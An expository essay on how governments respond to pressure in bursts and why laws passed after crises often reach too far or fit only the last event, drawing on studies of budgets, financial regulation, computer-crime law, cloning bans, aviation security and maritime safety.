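Nobody can measure all the pressures on a government, so researchers can't check directly whether it responds to them in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner instead considered how the sizes of policy changes would be distributed if it did. A national government faces thousands of problems, most of them unconnected. Under the central limit theorem, the sum or average of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, so the yearly changes in policy should follow one too if the government responds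 in proportion. If friction is at work, there should be more changes close to zero, fewer of moderate size and more very large ones than a bell curve predicts.

The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width, and a higher number means a taller peak and fatter tails. The seven changes in the threshold column above, six zeros and a 7, have a kurtosis of about 5.2.

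Kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so one extreme value can dominate it. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which uses the data in rank order and avoids high powers. L-kurtosis is about 0.123 for a normal distribution and can't exceed 1. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a recent debate about whether L-kurtosis is the best measure.

Friction in decision-making produces bursts, and so fat tails, only if it holds back weak signals much more than strong ones. Jones and colleagues write the response of a government without friction as R = βS, where S is the strength of the signal, β is the benefit of acting on it, and R is the change in policy. If friction subtracts a fixed amount C from every response, so that R = βS − C, the distribution of policy changes shifts but keeps its shape.

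Baumgartner and colleagues assembled 32 series of government and political activity from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They sorted all American bills and laws from 1947 to 2002 into 19 topics and calculated the percentage change in each topic's share from year to year. If transport went from 4 percent of all bills to 5 percent, for example, that counted as a 25 percent increase. The table gives the L-kurtosis of some of the series.

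| Series | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Bills | 0.21 (House), 0.23 (Senate) | 0.26 (includes government reports) | 0.32 |
| Laws | 0.25 | no separate figure | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48 and 0.54 | 0.43 and 0.49 | 0.64 |

They concluded that none of the 32 series was normally distributed. They had also predicted that the figures would rise from outside pressure to bills, laws and finally budgets, because each stage requires agreement from more people. The averages by stage support this in all three countries. Jones and colleagues had found the same ordering in American data using ordinary kurtosis, which averaged about 6 for elections, markets and news coverage, 23 for hearings, laws and similar activity, and 72 for budgets.

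The evidence that budgets change in bursts is strong, but the evidence that each extra procedural hurdle makes the bursts worse is mixed. Budgets are much burstier than other policy measures in every country. Laws, however, are only slightly burstier than bills in the United States, and they are less bursty than bills in Belgium, where the data cover only ten yearly changes. American executive orders have the same L-kurtosis as statutes, although an order needs one signature and a statute needs both houses and the president. In the 2003 data, statutes had lower kurtosis than congressional hearings, although a hearing is far easier to arrange than a law.

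A rival explanation to friction is that people copy one another, so a little attention can set off much more, as in a financial bubble. Such a cascade produces the same fat-tailed shape without any backlog. News organisations can switch topics easily, yet the L-kurtosis of *New York Times* coverage was 0.28, which suggests that friction is only part of the explanation. The Belgian study *Why are policy agendas punctuated?* (2010) starts from the hypothesis that both processes operate in parliament and the media, and that their relative strength depends on conditions such as how many actors there are and how much they communicate. If friction is the cause, years of earlier pressure will help to change a law after an accident, but a cascade could lead to a new law on a problem that had hardly troubled anyone the month before.

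Some bursts may be reasonable responses to a world that changes in bursts. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) compares American disaster relief with Social Security. Hurricane damage varies widely from year to year and relief spending follows it, while the number of older people grows slowly. Any government that paid for hurricane damage promptly and in full would have a fat-tailed relief budget.

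The kurtosis test suits a whole government better than a single subject. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that the central limit theorem doesn't apply to one policy area, where a few shocks may dominate the record. Kurtosis therefore can't show whether friction has affected the law on one technology, such as aviation or AI.

### Do slow-correcting governments have more disasters?

Some small problems that officials ignore may grow into disasters. In *Political institutions, punctuated equilibrium theory, and policy disasters*, Fagan (2023) uses the theory to predict where this will happen. Fagan defines a policy disaster as an extremely bad outcome that policymakers cause unintentionally, through negligence or a mistaken policy, and could have avoided. Errors should build up faster in countries with many veto players (people or bodies whose agreement a change requires), because correcting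 a policy is harder there. They should also build up where information flows poorly to those in charge. Fagan expected information to matter more than veto players.

The test, described in the 2021 preprint, used data on financial crises and on natural and technological disasters in seventy countries over sixty years. Fagan found strong evidence that countries with weaker information flows and more veto players tended to have a greater risk of disaster.

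This supports the theory only indirectly. Fagan compared political institutions with disasters, so the finding doesn't show that bigger bursts of change in a country's laws or budgets cause more disasters. Countries with poor information flows are also likely to differ in other ways that affect how much damage an earthquake or a bank failure does, and it is hard to separate those effects from the effect of information flows in this kind of comparison.

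Other research casts some doubt on Fagan's finding about veto players. Jennings, Lodge and Ryan, writing in the *European Journal of Political Research*, compared government blunders in several countries and concluded that constitutional features do not play a prominent role. The two studies can both be right, since a botched public project differs from a financial crisis. But the comparison makes Fagan's result on information look safer to rely on. That result suggests that a duty to report accidents might let officials correct a problem before it becomes a disaster, as well as draw attention after the event.

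### What the theory can't predict

Baumgartner and Jones's work describes the pattern of policy change over many years and subjects, but it doesn't predict when a particular law will pass. Jones and colleagues accept the comparison with earthquakes here too. Geophysicists know roughly how many large earthquakes to expect for every small one, but not when the next large one will come. The date in the invented example was easy to work out because the pressure and the threshold were given. In practice, nobody can observe either directly, and the threshold changes.

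The theory is also little help in predicting what a law will contain, let alone whether it will be good. The statute figures count the laws Congress passed on each topic, so a minor amendment counts as much as the Federal Aviation Act. The budget figures show that spending rose or fell sharply, but not what the money was for. Kingdon's account of ready proposals and the people who promote them is a better guide to content.

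Most bursts in the federal budget don't look like responses to disasters. Baumgartner and Epp examined 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US spending between 1947 and 2009 and counted the top and bottom 5 percent, 360 changes in all, as bursts. Disaster relief and insurance had 26 of these, or about 7 percent (the paper's text gives 29), tying with a miscellaneous military category for the most. Fifteen of the 26 were cuts, as one would expect when spending falls back after a bad year. Farm income support had 18 bursts. Some bursts in other categories may have followed disasters that can't be identified from the category names, such as an accident that led to a larger safety budget, so 7 percent probably underestimates how often disasters matter.

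New leaders don't explain the remaining bursts either. Baumgartner and Epp found that 10.12 percent of spending changes in a president's first budget year were bursts, compared with 10.04 percent in later years. In Britain, Baumgartner and colleagues found that only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities listed in the Queen's speech came in a new government's first year. Chaqués Bonafont, Brasil and Rey, in *The Punctuated Equilibrium Theory in Latin America*, list shifts in public opinion and election results alongside crises as common triggers, so elections may still trigger some bursts.

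The long periods between bursts may also be getting less quiet. In *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, Lewallen (2024) argues that changes in Congress during the 1990s disrupted the earlier pattern of small, regular adjustments by bringing more partisanship into specialist policymaking and making it easier for majority leaders to enact their agenda. Most of the American data behind the friction model predate those changes or come from the years just after them.

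## Why laws written in a crisis reach too far

Legislators who ignore a problem for years and then act all at once may go too far. But the size of a legal change doesn't show whether the new law covers the right conduct, which can only be judged by comparing the rule with the danger.

### Measuring how well a rule fits

A law can go too far and not far enough at the same time. Suppose that 20 kinds of conduct are dangerous, and legislators pass a rule covering 30 kinds, of which 12 are dangerous. The rule is overbroad because it restricts 18 harmless kinds of conduct, and underinclusive because it leaves 8 dangerous kinds legal.

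Legislators can usually make a rule less underinclusive by making it more overbroad, or the reverse. If they widen the rule to cover 50 kinds of conduct, including 18 of the dangerous ones, it misses only 2 dangerous kinds but restricts 32 harmless ones. Compared with the narrower rule, it catches 6 more dangerous kinds and restricts 14 more harmless ones. The wider rule is better if leaving one dangerous kind legal does more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as much harm as restricting a harmless kind. Soon after a disaster, many legislators would restrict far more than 14 harmless kinds to catch those 6 dangerous ones.

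The count is crude. It gives every kind of conduct equal weight, even though millions of people may do one thing every day and only three laboratories may do another. It also depends on people agreeing about which conduct is dangerous, and sometimes they don't.

### Legislating before anyone knows the cause

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. President Clinton announced tighter airport security that month, a commission under Vice President Gore proposed more in September, and Congress passed new security provisions in October. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. The security measures may have been useful for other reasons, but they did not address the cause of this crash. In 2008 the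 FAA ordered airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable.

Investigators eventually explained Flight 800, but a financial crisis may never be explained. Economists still disagree about what caused the 2008 crisis. One leading account, published in 2012, centred on a run in the market for short-term loans backed by securities, but new data cast doubt on it about a decade later. The law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that rules written without an understanding of a crisis will hit their target only by luck.

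A wide rule can still be sensible when the cause of a disaster is unknown. Suppose investigators have two equally likely explanations, and each points to a different set of 10 kinds of conduct. If legislators restrict both sets, they will restrict 10 harmless kinds. If they restrict only one, they have an even chance of choosing the right set or of restricting 10 harmless kinds while leaving 10 dangerous ones legal. On average, they restrict 5 harmless kinds and miss 5 dangerous ones. The wide rule is therefore better whenever missing a dangerous kind does more harm than restricting a harmless one. Once investigators find the cause, the wide rule reaches too far unless legislators narrow it.

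### Alarm that feeds on itself

People also tend to overestimate a danger in the weeks after a disaster, partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this can spread through a society in what it calls an availability cascade. Someone voices alarm about a risk, and others who know little about it take the alarm as evidence and repeat it. The more people talk about the risk, the more easily everyone can think of examples, and the more likely it seems. People with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or ignorant, so agreement appears wider than it is. The paper's examples include the crash of TWA Flight 800, the chemical waste under the Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, and the 1989 scare over Alar,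 a chemical that growers used on apples.

A cascade can also do good by drawing attention to a serious danger that officials have neglected. Kuran and Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules, and setting up a public scientific database so that people rely less on what others seem to believe. These proposals would slow a justified alarm as well as a false one, unless the database quickly made clear whether the danger was real.

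A related habit, reacting to how frightening a harm is while ignoring its probability, makes it hard to keep a rule narrow. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, people read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in water and said what they would pay to remove the risk. The amount did not vary even when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people said they would want about as much money to face a 1 percent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one. If voters react this way, a legislator gains little by limiting a rule to the conduct most likely to cause the harm.

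The experiments tested individuals. Sunstein and Zeckhauser extend the finding to governments through examples such as shark attacks and terrorism, but they did not measure legislation. Sunstein (2002) adds in *Probability Neglect* that people who ignore probability may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist. Ignoring probability could therefore explain both the years of inaction before a disaster and the broad rule after it.

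### Blame, borrowed proposals and slow repeal

Legislators who do nothing after a disaster can expect blame for the next one, while few voters will notice the harm an unnecessary restriction does. Romano argues that legislators who want re-election will therefore act quickly, even if they know that nobody can yet say what the best policy is.

Legislators can also shift blame to regulators by leaving decisions to them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law after the global financial crisis, required regulators to write 400 final rules and carry out 87 studies, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano thinks Congress more likely wanted someone else to answer for any failure than to leave the details to agencies that could learn more, because the timetable gave the agencies no time to learn. Her evidence fits that motive but doesn't prove it, since Congress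 often sets unrealistic deadlines in ordinary times too.

Lawmakers in a hurry also tend to use proposals that already exist, whatever their original purpose. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made auditors vouch for a company's internal financial controls. According to Romano, Congress copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks, where it formed part of the regulators' regular examinations, and applied it to public companies without considering whether it suited firms of every size. An old proposal can fit a new problem well, as Edward Curtis's plan for an aviation agency did in 1958, but it can cause trouble when nobody checks whether it fits.

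Wide definitions also protect drafters. A short list of prohibited acts may leave a gap that embarrasses them after the next disaster, while a phrase such as "without authorization" covers cases they haven't thought of. The people it unexpectedly covers usually have no part in the drafting.

This overreach matters largely because legislators are slow to correct a law, even once they know more. Congress took until 1999 to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and eight to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's auditing requirement. The same friction in the legislative process that delays a law before a crisis makes it hard to change afterwards. Some people also come to depend on a new law and support keeping it.

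### The iron law of financial regulation

Romano calls this pattern the iron law of financial regulation: Congress legislates on finance when it knows least, adds the new rules to the old ones, and seldom revisits them. The pattern has been studied more systematically in finance than in most other fields. Some of the best evidence is Romano's own, and it needs careful handling because she is also the thesis's main advocate.

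In earlier work she started from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of important banking laws and selected 25 statutes from 1927 to 2010. She classed ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during, or within two years after, the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91 or the global financial crisis of 2007–10. She then counted words that impose obligations and words that set conditions, such as those programmers use to make software branch. Crisis statutes scored three to four times higher on these counts than the others, and the volume of banking regulation grew faster after them.

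In *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a September 2025 workshop draft, Romano asks whether Congress also made these laws differently. She measured news coverage in the year before each final vote, counted legislative hearings (which examine a specific bill), and recorded the terms of debate in the House, where the majority's leaders can use a restrictive rule to limit or forbid amendments.

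| Measure | Crisis laws | Other laws | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television news items on banking, average | 15.1 | 1.1 | Statistically significant |
| Laws whose bills had a legislative hearing | 4 of 10 | 10 of 15 | Marginal |
| House debate under a restrictive rule | All but the two from the 1930s | Only one, in 1999 | Significant after allowing for the year |
| House votes dividing the two parties | Several | None | Not separable from who held power |

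The result on amendments is the most convincing. House leaders have used restrictive rules more and more since the 1980s, and many of the crisis laws were passed after that, but the difference remained when Romano controlled for the year. The result on hearings is weaker, because hearings became rarer for all banking bills and she could not separate that decline from the effect of a crisis. She also combined 47 variables into a single chart, on which crisis and other statutes form two clearly separate groups. The chart adds little, because she had already found differences on most of the variables.

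Romano's results also show that a crisis alone does not produce a large increase in regulation. Regulation grew by about 12 percent a year around the Depression laws and 11 percent around those of the global financial crisis, but by only 2 percent around the savings and loan laws. Congress passed five of the six savings and loan laws when one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least part of Congress, and newspapers paid less attention to that crisis. Romano now thinks that large increases in regulation come from a crisis combined with a large, united majority whose party also holds the presidency. Democrats had that majority in the cases that mattered most, so the data can't show what a Republican one would have done.

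None of these figures measures overbreadth. Romano says there is no accepted measure of how good a law is, and infers quality from procedure. Her word counts correspond roughly to the 30 kinds of conduct in the example above, but nothing in them corresponds to the 12. A major crisis might also justify a major law.

### Other routes from crisis to law

Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge have disputed the link between financial crises and legislation. In her draft, Romano replies that Congress passed important laws after every crisis she studied, and that she never claimed it passes them only then. Her earlier article, however, came close to saying that Congress passes comprehensive laws only after crises. Fifteen of the 25 statutes she examines date from calmer times, and the 1999 law that ended the separation of commercial and investment banking followed a merger between Citicorp and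 the insurer Travelers.

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 passed six years after the crisis that prompted it, the Panic of 1907. After the panic, Congress created a National Monetary Commission, which published more than thirty volumes of research on central banking. Its chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, proposed an association that bankers would largely control. The Democrats campaigned against his plan in 1912, won, and then borrowed its technical parts. President Wilson put a government board in Washington on top of privately owned regional banks, which was not what Aldrich or his allies wanted. The panic put banking reform on the agenda, but research, an election and bargaining shaped the law.

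Crises in other fields have also had very different results. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan, describes responses ranging from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to new incentives, disclosure duties, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), names Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps led to no significant regulatory change in the United States. It also points to the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain, which Congress created without a crisis. Because the book mostly covers crises that did lead to regulation, it can't show how often crises lead to new rules or how often those rules go too far.

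Balleisen (2014), in the conference presentation *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because officials need time to assess causes and to write and apply policies. That leaves time to correct a hurried statute through detailed rules.

John Coffee, a securities-law scholar, uses this possibility to defend laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley. As Romano reports his argument, ordinary investors are scattered and get a hearing only in a crisis, while financial firms dominate in quieter periods. He thinks too little reform is the greater danger, because agencies usually trim excessive rules fairly soon. He blames the cost of the auditing requirement on the board that applied it, not on Congress.

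Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on these questions all the time, and that agencies relaxed the auditing requirement largely because Congress pressed them to. She also cites research that found considerable costs and little sign that the Act's governance rules reduced audit failures. Congress later exempted the firms for which the requirement was most burdensome, which suggests that excess can shrink, but the exemption took eight years, a long time for a small company bearing the cost.

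### *WarGames* and computer crime

In the film *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager has his computer dial telephone numbers to find other machines. He gets into a military system and nearly starts a nuclear war. That summer the FBI identified a group of young people in Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including machines at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital in New York. Members of a House subcommittee watched a clip from the film at a hearing in September, and a House committee's report on the computer-crime bill described the film's portrayal of automatic dialling as realistic.

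The computer crime law that Congress passed in October 1984 was narrow, even though a frightening film and a real break-in to a hospital's computers had come within weeks of each other. People who used a computer without authorisation, or used authorised access for purposes beyond those allowed, committed a federal crime only if they obtained national-security secrets, obtained certain financial records, or interfered with information on a government computer. The hospital break-in would still not have been an offence under it. Congress already had a much wider proposal, a 1977 bill from Senator Abraham Ribicoff that covered computers operating in interstate commerce, but did not adopt it.

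Congress expanded the law in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, adding offences involving fraud, damage and stolen passwords. It also replaced the original law's language about purposes with the phrase "exceeds authorized access", defined as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". In 1996 it extended the ban on obtaining information to any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which came to mean nearly every connected computer as the internet spread. Congress never defined "without authorization". That vagueness had done limited damage while the law covered mostly government and bank computers, but now it affected almost everybody.

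In 2008 federal prosecutors charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped deceive a thirteen-year-old girl through a false MySpace profile. The girl had killed herself. The prosecutors argued that Drew's use of the website was unauthorised because she had broken its terms of service, and a jury convicted her of misdemeanours. The judge overturned the verdict in 2009, because under their reading of the law any website owner could decide what counted as a crime.

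The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, thirty-eight years after the film opened. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Court ruled six to three that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, regardless of why they use the parts they are allowed to enter. Justice Barrett wrote that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

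This history supports the points about vague definitions and slow correction much better than the point about haste. Congress added much of the overreach a decade or more after the film, with no comparable alarm to hurry it. A law that starts narrow can become overbroad when legislators reuse its words for a technology that has changed.

### Dolly and the cloning bans

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody had been hurt, but the news revealed a possible harm, since the same method might one day produce a child. The scientists had removed the nucleus from an egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a body cell. If the method worked with human cells, doctors could implant the resulting embryo to start a pregnancy, or researchers could study its cells without implanting it.

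President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in early March and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to study the subject. In June the Commission recommended a federal ban on attempts to create a child by cloning. It wanted the ban to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and it warned against wording that would stop scientists from cloning human genes and cells.

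Few members of Congress defended cloning a child, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A Senate bill of early 1998 would have banned cloning human embryos for any purpose. Scientists and patients' groups objected, and a vote to end debate failed 42 to 54. The House passed similarly broad bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The breadth of these bills divided people who agreed on banning the cloning of children, and Congress enacted no ban, broad or narrow, in those years.

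California acted within eight months of the announcement. Its law of October 1997 defined cloning as transferring a human nucleus into an egg to start a pregnancy that could result in a birth, so research remained legal, and the ban was to expire on 1 January 2003. An advisory committee studied the question and in 2002 recommended keeping the ban on cloning a child while allowing regulated research. The legislature made the ban permanent that September. Michigan's 1998 law banned making a cloned human embryo for any purpose, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison and no expiry date.

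Whether Michigan's law is overbroad depends on whether it is wrong to destroy an early embryo. People who see nothing wrong with studying early embryos will think the law forbids useful, harmless research, while people who think destroying an embryo is wrong will instead fault California's law for prohibiting too little. Waiting for more evidence may show how safe a procedure is, but it won't settle that moral disagreement.

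### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

California's first ban had a sunset clause, so it would expire on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. Romano recommends such clauses, lasting five or six years, for all financial laws passed in a crisis. By then, people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. An expiry date alone may lead only to a routine vote, so she would also have the original law state the criteria for judging it. Independent experts, with their own budget, would then recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the responsible committees did nothing by a deadline, the recommendation would go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

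In the late 1970s, 35 American state legislatures tested the general idea by passing sunset laws for their agencies. Studies from the period found that reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Many states later gave up because of the time and cost. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1974 with an expiry date and has kept renewing it. Romano admits that the evidence is limited and mostly qualitative. Coffee, like the legal scholars Robert Prentice and David Spence before him, finds it odd that she attacks Sarbanes-Oxley for resting on weak evidence and then proposes a remedy with so little evidence behind it. She points to the long American experience with sunset laws, but reviews of barbers' licensing boards and similar agencies provide little evidence about laws passed in a panic.

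Coffee's main objection is that a sunset review gives the regulated firms a second chance when the public has stopped paying attention. Romano replies that congressional hearings are more open than the agency proceedings in which firms would otherwise press their case. That is a fair point about openness, but it doesn't address how a sunset clause makes a law easier for firms to remove. To undo a permanent law, they must get a repeal through both houses and past the president, whereas a law with a sunset clause lapses if they stop its renewal at any one of those points.

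Suppose, for illustration, that Congress passes ten crisis laws, four bad and six sound, and that half of all attempts to repeal or renew a law fail. If the laws are permanent, two of the bad ones survive. If they all expire, the bad ones lapse, but so do three of the sound ones. Expiry is then better only if keeping a bad law does more than one and a half times as much harm as losing a sound one. That threshold stays the same if only one attempt in ten fails, because both losses shrink by the same proportion. A deadline probably makes renewals easier to pass than repeals, which strengthens the case for expiry dates. But the case still depends on how many crisis laws are bad, which nobody has measured.

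A crisis law can also expire too soon. The emergency-currency law that Congress passed in 1908, after the Panic of 1907, was due to expire on 30 June 1914. Congress extended it by a year in the Federal Reserve Act, and when war broke out in Europe that summer, banks used it to issue hundreds of millions of dollars in currency. Without the extension, the law would have expired about a month before banks needed it.

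Legislators can limit this risk by putting expiry dates only on the most doubtful parts of a law, as Congress did with some surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. They can also schedule a review and a vote but keep the law in force unless they change it. This protects sound laws from lapsing but removes much of the pressure to fix bad ones. Legislators who revisit a law also don't always narrow it. Congress amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act eight times between 1988 and 2008, mostly to extend it. This is a good argument for Romano's insistence on written criteria. By 2008, a panel instructed to look for prosecutions of people who had threatened nobody's computer could have considered the Drew case.

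## Why laws written in a crisis fit only the last event

Haste can also make a law too narrow, so that it misses dangers similar to the one that prompted it. In 1988 Congress made it illegal for a video shop to reveal which films a customer had rented. The Senate bill also protected people who borrowed library books, but a committee removed that part a month before President Reagan signed the law.

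### What a single case leaves out

Investigators and survivors can tell lawmakers a great deal about the disaster that happened, but few witnesses talk about the accidents that could have happened instead. Drafters then tend to regulate what everybody saw, usually a device, a place or a type of person, rather than the mechanism that did the harm. In October 2010 terrorists in Yemen hid bombs in printer cartridges and sent them as air freight. Within weeks the United States banned larger toner and ink cartridges from passenger planes, although the same explosive would have fitted inside many other objects.

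In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland points out that people like simple explanations and tend to deflect blame from the powerful. A rule about the specific object involved in the disaster suits both tendencies.

A narrow bill also faces less opposition, because every further industry or agency it covers may lobby against it. The organisation at fault may be too embarrassed to fight after a disaster, but the others aren't. Firms that can't stop a law can still try to limit it to the accident that prompted it, or delay the parts that cost them money. On its *Aviation Security* page, Victims of Pan Am Flight 103, a group of relatives of people killed in the 1988 bombing, accuses the airlines of fighting for years to put off security measures as too expensive. The relatives are not neutral, but the airlines paid for passenger screening at the time, so they had a reason to resist.

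### A list of 146 films

In September 1987, during the Senate hearings on Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, the Washington weekly *City Paper* published a profile of him based on 146 films his family had rented. A video store clerk had given the reporter the list, according to KSAT's *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (2026). Representative Al McCandless introduced a bill on 21 October, less than a month later.

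The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988) describes only one similar incident, in which a lawyer in a child custody case informally asked for a record of every film the husband had rented. Senators from both parties saw a much wider danger. Patrick Leahy warned that computers would make it easy to work out what a person bought, ate and watched, and whom they telephoned. In 1977 a federal privacy commission had recommended a broad remedy, that organisations holding confidential records should generally need the person's consent to disclose them. It had discussed insurance, telephone, employment and medical records, among others. Congress instead protected particular kinds of records, including bank records in 1978, cable viewing records in 1984 and now video tape records.

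The Act covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The committee explained that a department store selling tapes would have to protect only its records of tape sales.

The sponsors had included libraries because they saw a close tie between what people watch and what they read. But the FBI wanted to get library records without going to a court, using a "national security letter", a demand signed by its director or a deputy. According to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*, a House subcommittee refused the FBI's request on 4 October 1988, and its chairman, Robert Kastenmeier, said he would take his bill no further. The next day the Senate committee, expecting the same fight, removed libraries from its own bill and approved the rest. In its haste, it left the word "library" in one of the definitions.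 The Senate passed the bill on 14 October, and the House soon followed by voice vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill* reported.

The committee said it left out library records because it could not settle how the rules should apply to law enforcement. Nobody argued that they were less private than video records. Video shops had no opponent like the FBI, and the only trade-body witness in the committee's report, from the Video Software Dealers Association, told the custody story.

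### Shoes, then liquids

Before September 2001, past attacks had largely shaped American aviation security policy, and nobody had comprehensively assessed the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Aviation Security Policy, Strategy, and Mode-Specific Plans*. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) set out to make a comprehensive review, but took the suitcase bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as its "point of reference". After TWA Flight 800 crashed, President Clinton gave the Gore Commission 45 days to plan the deployment of new machines for detecting sophisticated explosives. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used short blades, not explosives, and the FAA at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades of up to about four inches.

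Bombs were a reasonable priority in the 1990s, because one had recently killed 270 people and hijackings in the United States had become rare. The mistake was to neglect the threat of hijackings while dealing with bombs.

On 22 December 2001, Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. The FAA had warned airlines about shoe bombs earlier that month. Screeners began checking shoes after Reid's attempt. In August 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had created after the September 11 attacks, made nearly all passengers take their shoes off. That same month, British police broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives hidden in soft-drink bottles. Within hours, British and American authorities banned almost all liquids from cabins. They later allowed containers of up to about 100 millilitres.

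Specialists already knew about both methods when the rules arrived. In December 1994, Ramzi Yousef smuggled a liquid explosive onto a Philippine Airlines flight in a contact-lens bottle and built a bomb that killed a passenger. The rule on liquids came almost twelve years later, after a plot that hurt no one but could have killed thousands.

Reid's shoe bomb used mainly PETN, a powerful explosive that metal detectors can't find. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab carried PETN in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in December 2009, and the 2010 printer cartridge bombs contained it too. A rule aimed at explosives in general would have required screeners to find them wherever a person or parcel might carry them. The authorities instead dealt with shoes, then bottles, then the area under clothes (with body scanners), then printer cartridges. The United States dropped the general shoe rule in July 2025.

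Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, which includes aviation security among its cases, asks whether officials learn from disasters or only change policy after them. The rule requiring passengers to remove their shoes is clearly a policy change. If officials learned anything from Richard Reid's attempted shoe bombing, they learned much more about how to use one checkpoint than about why a checkpoint built around metal detectors had missed him.

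A law that responds only to the last event can also neglect other industries that face the same threat. Between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2011, terrorists attacked airliners and airports 75 times worldwide, killing 157 people, and attacked trains and buses nearly 2,000 times, killing about 4,000, according to RAND's Homeland Security and Defense Center. The risk to passengers was therefore much wider than aviation. This doesn't prove that governments spent too much on protecting planes, since security may be the reason so few aviation attacks succeeded, and one bomb on an airliner can kill everyone aboard.

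### Lifeboats for the *Titanic*

When the *Titanic* hit an iceberg on 14 April 1912, it had about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. Around 1,500 died. British rules from the 1890s set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, and the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* was more than four times that size and carried more boats than the law required.

In January 1914 thirteen countries signed a convention in London on safety at sea. It called for a lifeboat place for everyone on board, continuous radio watches on many ships, stronger rules on watertight compartments, and a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic. Although the convention covered far more than lifeboats, its best-known parts closely match what happened to the *Titanic*.

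Having enough lifeboats for everyone helps most when a ship sinks slowly and stays fairly level, as the *Titanic* did for more than two and a half hours. On 29 May 1914 the *Empress of Ireland*, which had enough lifeboats for everyone, collided with another ship in fog on the St Lawrence River. It rolled over and sank in about fourteen minutes, before the crew could launch most of the boats, and more than 1,000 people died.

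The US Seamen's Act of March 1915 tightened the requirements for lifeboats. On 24 July that year the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion steamer with about 2,500 people aboard, rolled over while still tied to a wharf in the Chicago River, and 844 died. The transport historian George Hilton argued in a 1995 book that the response to the *Titanic* had helped cause the capsize. By his account, three weeks before the disaster the owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing 14 or 15 tons in all, high up on a ship that was already unstable, and nobody tested her stability afterwards.

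The timing supports Hilton's argument, and so does the physics, because weight placed high on a ship makes it easier to tip. At least one Great Lakes steamship manager had also warned Congress that extra lifeboats could make some lake vessels turn over, but it was easy to dismiss the warning as an owner's attempt to save money.

But the *Eastland* had nearly capsized with some 3,000 passengers in 1904, eight years before the *Titanic* sank. Her crew kept her upright by filling and emptying ballast tanks, and in 1935 a federal appeals court blamed her 1915 capsizing on the engineer's handling of them. At an average of 140 pounds, 2,500 passengers would weigh about 175 tons, roughly twelve times as much as the added boats and rafts, and many of the passengers were on the upper decks. The extra boats may have done more harm indirectly, by qualifying the ship to carry a few hundred more people,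 since 200 passengers weigh about as much as the boats and rafts did.

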